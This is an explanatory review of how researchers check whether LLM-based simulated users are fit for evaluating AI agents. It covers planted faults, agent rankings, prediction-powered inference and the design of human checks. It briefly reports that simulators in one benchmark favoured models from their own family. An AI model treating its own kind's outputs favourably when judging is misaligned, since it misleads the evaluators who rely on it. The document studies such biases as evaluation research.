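Researchers who build simulated users usually publish a quality score, such as one for how closely the simulator's messages resemble real ones. An evaluator who picks a simulator by its score assumes that any error serious enough to spoil an evaluation would also lower the score. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by planting known faults in simulated users and checking whether the scores fell.

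The researchers started from records of real people asking AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and logos. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the person's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. In the control run, GPT-5.6 Terra played that person with a new agent, starting from the person's real opening message and files. In the faulty run, the researchers changed only one part of the set-up, for example by telling the simulated user to approve broken work. Comparing the two runs of each session controls for differences between sessions, since a long and difficult project affects both scores.

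A measure counted as detecting a fault if the faulty runs scored lower on average and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. For measures that describe a whole population of users, the researchers drew 100 sessions at a time, 200 times, and required the faulty runs to score lower in at least 97.5% of the draws. A suite of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures did. The table gives the results for three existing suites.

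| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States all requirements at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
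| Forgets requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Helps the agent debug | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |

The three suites detected six, five and six of the ten faults, and together they detected all but favouritism. These counts are generous, because a suite with many measures is more likely to detect a fault by luck. If ten independent measures each had a 2.5% chance of a false detection, at least one would produce one 22% of the time. Some detections were also marginal. SWE-Together's score for forgotten requirements fell by only 0.018, with a confidence interval starting at 0.001.

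A fourth set of measures, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, detected none of the faults. A different team, Zhou and colleagues, built the index from their study of people playing customers. It missed the faults partly because it describes populations, and samples of 100 sessions were too small to give stable results. When the simulated users changed their writing style, the index fell in 91% of draws, too few to count as a detection.

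### Faulty users with good scores

The simulated user who favoured one agent had instructions to excuse its errors, accept imperfect work and give warmer feedback, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. A check that scores conversations one at a time is unlikely to detect this bias, because some real users are warm and forgiving, so each conversation may look normal. The fault is that the simulated user treats one agent differently from the others, as simulators in EIBench did when they favoured their own models.

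SimulatorArena came close to detecting favouritism because it compares agent rankings. Favouritism reduced the agreement between its ranking and a reference ranking by 0.03, but the confidence interval just reached zero. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own ranking measure detected a fall of 0.04, though it works only when the favouritism is frequent. It separated faulty populations from sound ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) when all the runs with the favoured agent were faulty, but barely better than chance (AUC 0.55) when a tenth of them were.

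The three suites had a worse problem with users who approved broken work. Each suite can be reduced to a composite score, and all the composites rated populations of these users above sound ones in practically every comparison. A user who approves everything makes fewer corrections, seems less frustrated and gives higher ratings. SWE-Together's measures, for example, scored the faulty users higher because they made about seven fewer corrections per session. Few corrections are a good sign about the agent if the user is honest, but counting them in the user's favor raises the scores of users with this fault. The table credits SimulatorArena with a detection because its score for writing style fell, even though its composite rated the faulty users higher.

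The new suite detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the suite around the same principles, so faults designed by other researchers would be a fairer test. The suite also has the problem it was meant to solve, because a score for overall resemblance can improve when a second error offsets the first. Users who stopped too early scored higher for realistic population behaviour because the control users carried on for longer than real people, so stopping early brought sessions closer to the human length. When half the users approved broken work, the population's mix of messages usually scored as more realistic than a sound population's. The control users may have complained more than people do, so that some undeserved approval moved the average closer to the human one.

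Reading transcripts is not a dependable alternative. Human raters who saw both runs of a pair correctly identified the faulty one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. For favouritism, they were right 53% of the time.

### Three levels of checking

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking simulators at three levels:

- **Agent rankings.** A judge model labels each of the user's reactions. Accepting the work or ending the session counts in the agent's favour, and correcting or rejecting the work counts against it. The resulting ranking of agents is compared with a reference ranking.
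- **Population behaviour.** This compares simulated and real users as groups, including the kinds of message they send, the length of their sessions, their reactions to errors and how much of the information comes from the user.
- **Individual sessions.** A judge model checks whether each simulated user kept the real person's goal, requirements and manner.

The suite was applied to six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the ranking included nine agents. All scores are out of 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

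| Simulator | Agent rankings | Population behaviour | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

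No simulator led at all three levels. An evaluator who chose by overall score would pick the Sonnet 5 simulator, but its ranking of the agents had a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.44 with the reference, compared with 0.67 for SimulatorArena's. Of the 36 pairs among the nine agents, the Sonnet 5 simulator ordered 26 correctly and SimulatorArena's ordered 30. Across the six simulators, the scores for population behaviour and agent rankings were almost unrelated, although six is too few to establish much.

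A believable simulated user can be useless for comparing agents. In one example, a real person had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user, which had no planted fault, called both packages "perfect".

The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent, but it is not fully independent of the simulation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real people's reactions and the simulated users'. If the model mistakes polite hesitation for acceptance, an agent that tends to provoke polite hesitation would rank too high in both lists, and the shared error would look like agreement. Having people label a sample of the real reactions would show how serious this problem is.

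Even correctly labelled reactions may be the wrong thing to measure. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the panel's satisfaction did not help predict success. The raters were reading conversations they had not taken part in, and users who open the files they asked for are better informed. But a simulator can match human satisfaction ratings and still be a poor guide to whether an agent does its job.

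### Human-likeness and correct rankings

A common test of a simulator's realism is to train a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulator passes if the classifier can't. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined whether simulators that pass this test also rank search engines correctly. The experiment produced 48 data points from four simulators of how people click on search results, two collections of real search sessions and six repetitions. The correlation between the classifier's success and the accuracy of the rankings was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

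On one collection, the classifier detected two of the simulators about equally easily, with AUCs of 0.910 and 0.919. The one that took relevance into account when clicking ordered 41 of 45 pairs of search engines correctly. The other, which clicked based only on a result's position on the page, ordered 24 correctly, about as many as guessing would. On the other collection, the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking, so a simulator did not need to be hard to detect to rank search engines well.

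Some narrower measures did better. Simulators whose clicks went about as far down the page as real users' clicks tended to rank search engines more accurately, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.43, which explains only 18% of the variation. The evidence is also limited because the search engines were artificial, the reference was a set of relevance labels, and none of the simulators was a language model in conversation. The 48 points come from only eight combinations of simulator and collection, so they contain less information than 48 independent points would.

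### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar gap in survey experiments. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Participants then reported their beliefs and support for climate policies, and could do a task that led to trees being planted. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each person from a profile.

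On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' answers differed from the real person's by an average of 24 to 26 points. Simple regressions fitted to human data did little better, at 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was only 0.10.

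A simulator can score well on realism and still miss the effect of a message. Suppose a message raises everyone's support for a policy by three points. A simulator that correctly predicts each person's answer without the message, and predicts the same answer with it, is never more than three points off but shows no effect. An error that is the same in every answer makes a simulator look less realistic, but it cancels out when the effect is calculated as the difference between answers with and without the message. Most of the variation in answers is between people, so a realism score depends mostly on predicting who holds which opinion, and only a little on predicting how a message changes it.

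Li and Ji found that choosing a prompt for its realism usually increased the error in the estimated effects of messages. They compared prompts on people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that did best in this comparison, which included real answers from six similar people, made the simulated answers more realistic for all three models but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A prompt that made the model reason from the person's values reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher choosing by realism would not consistently have picked it.

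One cause seems to be that the models infer actions from opinions. Participants' belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with their tree planting, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that produced the most accurate effects raised the correlation to 0.75, further from the human figure. The models were also small and fairly old, and all the messages were about climate change. Li and Ji found the same weak link between realism and accurate effects in two further climate experiments. They recommend using simulated effects for screening and generating hypotheses until researchers have validated them directly.

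### Matching the check to the use

For exploration, it is reasonable to check realism, because a simulator can only reveal problems that arise from things it does. The check should cover the range of behaviour as well as the average, and it should be hard to pass through superficial resemblance alone. When Zerhoudi and colleagues gave a model real search messages as examples, it wrote messages of almost exactly the human length, but a classifier could still tell them from real ones with an AUC of 0.94.

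Realism also helps when developers use simulated users to train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. This is good evidence that the second simulator is better for training, but the study did not test whether either could rank existing assistants correctly.

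If a simulator is used to compare systems, its rankings need to be checked against human data on systems of the same kind that are about as close in quality as the ones being compared. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, a simulated customer and a judge model ranked 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as their actual task success, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The judge could see the customer's goal and what the agent had done in the company's systems. But it preferred the worse agent 31% of the time when success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. The 31% is the relevant error rate for an evaluator choosing between two similar agents.

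A claim about how often an agent succeeds needs a separately reported check on the error in that rate. The full User-Sim Index is an average of six scores, four for behaviour, one for the user's ratings of the agent and one for the accuracy of success rates. GPT-5.1's success rates were much less accurate than GPT-4o's, with a calibration error 7.6 points larger, but that difference lowers its index by only 1.3 points. GPT-5.1 still scored higher overall, at 73.5 against 71.2. Zhou and colleagues warn that the index doesn't replace its components.

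A more realistic simulator can estimate performance levels more accurately if the behaviour that becomes realistic determines the outcome. In the conversational search experiments of Zerhoudi and colleagues, an ordinary prompted simulator's queries found something relevant on 57% of the turns where real users' queries found nothing, so a developer relying on it would have missed most of the failures. Training the simulator on real messages reduced this to 14% without changing the ranking of the search systems. The researchers could detect the improvement only by comparing the simulator's queries with those of real users.

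### When a planted fault can replace a human check

Researchers can test whether a quality check detects a particular error without human data if they plant the error themselves, because they then know what the check should find. For example, if they alter simulated users to approve broken work and the quality score rises, they can reject the score. Researchers can also plant the fault in the system being tested. Bodhwani and colleagues crippled some copies of an agent, for example by limiting how many steps it could take, which cut its success rate from 66% to 5%. The simulated customer and judge separated the broken copies from the working ones perfectly, but satisfaction ratings hardly changed. A simulation that fails to rank a crippled agent below a working one is unfit for comparing agents.

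Evaluators can also use planted faults to measure how small an error a check can detect. Suppose an evaluator compares the gap between two assistants' simulated scores with the gap between their human scores, and the difference between the gaps has a standard error of two points. The evaluator can add a known bonus to one assistant's simulated scores and repeat the check on resampled data. The difference would be statistically significant about 85% of the time with a six-point bonus, but only 17% of the time with a two-point bonus. If the assistants are really three points apart, a four-point bonus for the worse one would reverse their order and go undetected about half the time, so passing this check would be weak evidence that the simulated order is right.

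Planting faults in a simulator can't show how the unmodified simulator differs from people. The paired design measures the change from the control, so any error present in both runs cancels out. If the control user and the faulty user both trust confident answers too much, comparing them can't reveal it. Biases shared with the system under test are errors of this kind, and agreement among several simulators would not reveal them either. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of, and a fault that comes from an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally. A simulator instructed to show favouritism makes excuses and uses warm words, whereas a model's preference for models from its own family may come only from familiar phrasing, which is less visible.

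Planting faults in a simulator can't reveal how often people behave a certain way either. An evaluator can make a simulated user twice as easy to persuade and confirm that the measured persuasion rate rises, which shows that the measure responds to susceptibility. But only a study with people can show whether the simulated user was originally about as easy to persuade as a person.

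## Confirmatory claims that combine simulated and human responses

In the validate-then-simulate strategy, researchers run a new study on a simulator alone because its responses matched people's in earlier studies. Hullman and colleagues argue that this cannot support a confirmatory claim, however close the earlier match. The error rates that confirmation requires hold for simulated responses only if there is no training leakage and the simulator's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares, the two conditions that Ludwig and colleagues set out.

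A good record does not establish either condition for a new study. To rule out leakage, researchers need a model with public training data or a study that is clearly newer than the model. For the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, companies usually disclose only a training cut-off date. To rule out related errors, researchers would need to know how people in the new study will differ from their simulated counterparts, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

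Hullman and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a study of whether political affiliation predicts charitable donations. If the simulator overstates donations by one party's supporters and understates donations by the other's, it gets the gap between the parties wrong. An earlier study that compared young and old donors could have found a perfect match between simulated and human responses without revealing this error.

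Researchers also misjudge which tasks are similar enough for a match to carry over from one to another. A person who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that people would find just as easy. Yet some researchers have seen models play trust games realistically and concluded that models can be used to study human trust in general.

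A past match supports a narrower claim if the researcher defines a complete set of scenarios and tests a random sample of them on people. Manning and Horton (2025) did this with economic games. They used part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure how well the model predicted human behaviour. The resulting confidence interval holds for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. But it covers only the model's accuracy within that set, so an effect estimated from the model's predictions could still be wrong.

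### The prediction-powered estimator

Researchers can measure the simulator's errors in the new study instead of assuming they are harmless. They collect human responses to some of the study's cases, run the simulator on the same cases and many more, and use the human responses to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

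Suppose $n$ people talk to an assistant. A simulator then plays the same people in the same scenarios, and also plays $N$ other members of the population who did not take part. The estimated human average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\,(\bar F_n - \bar F_N).$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average human response, $\bar F_n$ is the simulator's average on the same cases, and $\bar F_N$ is its average on the large set. The weight $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much the simulated responses count. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the human average.

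Suppose the assistant persuades 18% of 200 people. The simulator gives 40% for those people and 43% for 10,000 others. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is

$$0.18 - (0.40 - 0.43) = 0.21.$$

The simulator overstates persuasion by 22 points on the cases with human data, but both simulated averages include this bias, so subtraction removes it. If the simulator added another 20 points everywhere, the simulated averages would be 60% and 63%, and the estimate would still be 21%. The three-point gap between the simulated averages suggests that the 200 participants were, by chance, slightly harder to persuade than the population, so the formula adjusts the human average upward. Such gaps would average zero over many random samples, so the estimate is centred on the true human average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the simulator is useless.

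This guarantee fails if the simulator has learned from the human responses in the sample. Suppose a developer had fine-tuned it on the 200 responses and it had memorised them. It would then give 18% for the participants but still give 43% for everyone else, so the estimate would be $0.18 - (0.18 - 0.43) = 0.43$. The estimate would contain the simulator's full error, but the reported margin of error would be only about one point.

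The participants and the large set must also come from the same population, which rules out the invented personas common in simulated tests. If the simulator gave 55% for 10,000 invented personas, the estimate would be 33%, and the increase would come from the choices of whoever wrote the personas. An evaluator using PPI needs profiles and scenarios sampled from real use.

### The limit on added precision

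An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the PPI estimate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated responses to the same case. The best weight is $\lambda^* = \rho\,\sigma_Y/[(1+n/N)\,\sigma_F]$, and substituting it gives

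$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

As the number of simulated cases grows, $N/(n+N)$ approaches 1, so the variance approaches $1-\rho^2$ times its value with human data alone. In that limit, adding the simulated responses reduces the variance as much as multiplying the number of human participants by $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

| Correlation ρ | Reduction in people needed | Equivalent increase in participants |
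|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.35 | 12% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.71 | 50% | about 100% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 426% |

Halving the human sample therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71, and generating more simulated conversations can't make up for a lower correlation. Chen, Guo and Li show that no other unbiased method does better for yes-or-no responses in large samples. For graded responses, a non-linear conversion of the simulated answers can sometimes do better.

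If $\rho$ is 0.35 in the persuasion example, the best weight is about 0.27 and the estimate is 18.8%. Its margin of error is 5.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the human data alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the margin would be 7.1 points, as if the study had 112 participants instead of 200. The earlier figure of 21% was unbiased, but less precise than the estimate from the human data alone.

The simulator's 22-point overstatement cancels from the average but still reduces precision. When people give in 18% of the time and their simulated counterparts 40% of the time, the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes cannot exceed 0.57, even if every person who gives in has a counterpart who also does. Researchers can avoid this particular ceiling by running each case several times and using the share of runs in which the simulated user gives in.

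Researchers also have to estimate the best $\lambda$ from a small human sample, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed responses, PPI beats human data alone only if $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is about 0.07 with 200 people and 0.24 with 20. Choosing $\lambda$ and calculating the estimate from the same people also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow, which is a serious fault in a confirmatory test. Researchers can avoid this by choosing $\lambda$ in each half of the sample, applying it to the other half and averaging the two results. With 200 people, this raises the threshold to about 0.10.

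### Calibrating a comparison

Simulation alone correctly estimates the difference between two assistants only if the simulator has the same bias with both. PPI doesn't require this if there are human responses for both assistants, because the researcher corrects each rate separately before subtracting. If the true persuasion rates are 12% and 20%, a human study needs about 326 people per assistant for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If simulated and human responses have a correlation of 0.35 for each assistant, PPI lowers that to about 286.

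When the same people try both assistants, the gain depends on a different correlation. Chen, Guo and Li show that the simulator has to predict the difference between each person's two responses, that is, who is more affected by B than by A. A simulator could be good at identifying gullible people and still fail at this. If it predicts the same gap for everyone, it could also get the average gap right and add no precision. Since the simulators in PRISM-X were poor at predicting individuals' preferences among systems, evaluators should measure this correlation in a pilot study before counting on any savings.

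### Reported gains

The gains so far have been modest. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose using PPI to plan studies that combine people with simulated participants. They measure the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human responses that would give the same precision without simulation. Hullman and colleagues report that in the application to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

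In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested PPI on three US survey questions, one about diet and two about economic and political opinion. They generated answers in four ways, using four fairly small models, and corrected them with 100 human responses per question. Before correction, the average error of the four methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. After correction with a tuned $\lambda$, it ranged from about 3% to 5%.

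Most of that improvement came from the human responses. The tuned $\lambda$ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the estimates stayed close to the human averages, which are unbiased on their own. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, on the diet question, equivalent to 14 more respondents. The method that achieved it averaged a 7% gain across the three questions, and the others averaged 1% to 4%. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, every method made the estimates less precise, reducing the effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%.

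The best method also based each persona on the person's earlier survey answers, which AI evaluators often lack. A correction that works for the whole population can still make the estimate for one group worse. In the diet data, Krsteski and colleagues found that an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A claim about vulnerable users therefore requires human responses from that group.

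Fine-tuning the simulator on human responses could raise the correlation. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a fine-tuning method that reduced the real data needed by 53% to 69%. But fine-tuning alone does not give PPI's guarantee, and researchers can't reuse the same responses for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues had 1,000 human responses and got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

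Some larger figures measure "equivalent sample size", which *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines as the amount of training data a conventional model needs to predict as accurately as the language model. That number could be in the thousands even when the gain in effective sample size is close to zero, because both models may predict individuals poorly.

Better simulators should produce larger gains, but people's inconsistency limits those gains. Hullman and colleagues point to many studies in which people answered the same question differently on different occasions. If two such answers correlate at 0.5, even a simulator that perfectly predicted each person's long-run average answer would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with a single response. For such a question, a perfect simulator could reduce the human sample needed by at most half.

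### Other corrections

*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami and colleagues, subtracts the simulator's average error on the cases with human responses from the simulated average. In the persuasion example this gives $0.43 - (0.40 - 0.18) = 0.21$, the same as PPI with $\lambda = 1$, so it can lose precision in the same way. Its advantage is that it also works when researchers test disputed cases on people more often than other cases, as they might when checking a screen, as long as they know each case's chance of selection.

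Ludwig and colleagues describe *plug-in bias correction*, in which the researcher uses the calibration sample to learn how the simulator's error depends on the features of a case. If the simulator overstates persuasion by 30 points in conversations about shopping and by 10 in conversations about politics, the researcher subtracts the matching amount from the simulated responses on each topic. The result is reliable only if the researcher has learned the pattern of errors accurately, whereas PPI estimates stay centred on the human average however poor the simulator is.

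Both methods assume that the human responses, adjusted for known selection probabilities, represent the target population. But paid online raters tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and many decline to rate disturbing material. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) address both problems for ratings of AI output. They train one model to predict human ratings from the characteristics of the rater and the content, and from the rating a language model gives when playing that rater. A second model gives more weight to people and content under-represented in the sample. Statisticians call the resulting estimate doubly robust because it is valid if either model is good enough.

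In tests on artificial and partly artificial data, Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary PPI and simulated ratings alone both gave confidence intervals that missed the true value far too often when the sample was unrepresentative. Their method kept its stated accuracy under more severe sampling bias, but it still assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in the sample and the target population. If lonely people respond differently to a companion chatbot and nobody recorded loneliness, reweighting by age or education will not correct the estimate.

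### Equivalence tests as a gate

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) proposes a protocol in which simulated responses could supply the final estimate. Researchers first collect at least 500 pairs of human and simulated responses. They abandon the simulation if its average bias is as large as the effect they want to detect, or if its responses are more than ten times as variable as people's. Otherwise, they generate a larger simulated sample, estimate the effect from it, and use an equivalence test to compare that estimate with a human one.

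An ordinary test does not suit this comparison because a small study can easily miss a large difference. Under an equivalence test, the simulation fails unless the data rule out a difference larger than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. This final step is essential because the earlier check on average bias can miss errors that differ between the conditions.

However, a genuine equivalence test needs many more people than Yang's examples suggest. In one example, a survey experiment has a true effect of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang reports establishing equivalence within a margin of 0.02 ($p < 0.01$) with 100 people and 123 simulated respondents per condition. But the variances given imply a standard error of about 0.039 for the difference between the human and simulated effects, so the $p$-value would have been about 0.3 even if the two estimates had matched exactly. A perfect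 simulator would need a comparison sample of about 1,700 people per condition to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level.

In general, an equivalence test with a margin one third the size of the effect needs about ten times as many people as a direct test of the effect. The protocol therefore can't reduce the number of participants needed for a single claim unless the margin is so wide that passing means little. It could reduce the total if researchers reused the simulator for later claims without testing it again, but then they would be relying on its past resemblance to human responses, which is what Hullman and colleagues object to.

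Yang does not recommend the protocol for safety decisions. A table of possible uses excludes "safety-critical claims without independent human validation", and the discussion of scope excludes all safety-critical applications, a category that includes much of alignment evaluation. Yang argues that guarantees that hold only as samples become very large are not enough for safety assessments, clinical trials or policy decisions when lives are at stake.

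### Whether the simulation is still worth running

Hullman and colleagues themselves raise the objection that researchers who need human data to correct a simulator may as well use the human data alone. For many single estimates, this objection is right. Suppose a study needs 1,000 participants at $8 each, the price in one of Yang's examples. If simulated and human responses have a correlation of 0.35, PPI reduces the number of participants needed by about 120, saving just under $1,000. Spending a few days building and checking the simulator would cost more.

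The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because PPI uses the real study as its calibration sample, so every human response counts towards the estimate. A researcher who has already built a simulator for screening can add its predictions to the human study at little extra cost. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, by Van Loon and Kanopka, takes this approach to randomised experiments, treating predictions as additional measurements instead of substitutes for people. They have also released software for the analysis, described in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

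Simulation is also more useful when researchers can't recruit more participants, whatever their budget. If only 60 people with a rare condition are willing to take part, a 14% gain is worth having, although with so few people PPI helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.13. For severe harms, ethical limits rule out a human sample, so there are no human responses to calibrate against and no basis for a corrected rate.

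In alignment evaluation, calibrating the judge instead of the simulated user probably reduces the need for human data the most. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when models label text, because human raters agree on labels more than people agree in their opinions and choices. Suppose real participants talk to the assistant, a model scores every transcript for false claims, and human raters score a random sample. If the model's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.8, the evaluator needs up to 64% fewer human ratings for the same precision. Because all the users are real, the correction only has to account for the judge's errors.

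### Designing an independent human check

A confirmatory claim needs a human study whose result does not depend on the simulator being right. Before collecting responses, the researchers should register the claim, the margin, the sample size and the analysis. The claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the assistant misleads fewer than 5% of users" rather than "the assistant rarely misleads users." If the true rate is 2%, a study with about 250 people has an 80% chance of confirming the 5% claim. Researchers who plan to report both a human-only estimate and a PPI estimate should say in advance which one decides the claim, so that they can't later choose whichever supports it.

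The participants should be a random sample of the people the claim is about, in situations sampled from the assistant's actual use. Few evaluators have a list of all users to sample from, so most will have to recruit from a panel and adjust for known differences between the panel and those users. They should record who declined to take part or left early, and when. If the people most upset by a conversation leave before the final question, the remaining responses will make the assistant look safer than it is.

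The human responses used to check the simulator must not have influenced it. This rules out fine-tuning on them and, less obviously, trying ten prompts and keeping the one that best matches them. Researchers can set aside some human responses for such choices and use the rest only for the check. They should freeze the simulator and save its predictions before the human study starts. If they publish the transcripts afterwards, later models may be trained on them, so the next check will need new scenarios as well as new participants.

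Outcome data should come from people. Studies of persuasion should measure participants' own beliefs or decisions, and studies of reply content should use ratings by people who do not know which assistant wrote each reply. PPI corrects the simulated responses towards whatever the researcher treats as the truth. If a language model scores the human conversations, the corrected estimate will reflect that model's scoring, including any bias it shares with the simulator or the assistant.

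Finally, the check applies only to the assistant, simulator and population studied. A new version of the assistant may persuade people in ways that the simulator does not reflect, and a new version of the simulator has different errors. People's behaviour also changes, so Yang recommends periodically comparing simulators with fresh human samples. Evaluators can detect a change in the simulator just by rerunning it on saved cases, and avoid unannounced changes by using a model with fixed, downloadable weights. A change in the assistant requires new human responses. Pooling these with the old ones would assume that the simulator's error had stayed the same, and the check was meant to replace that assumption.
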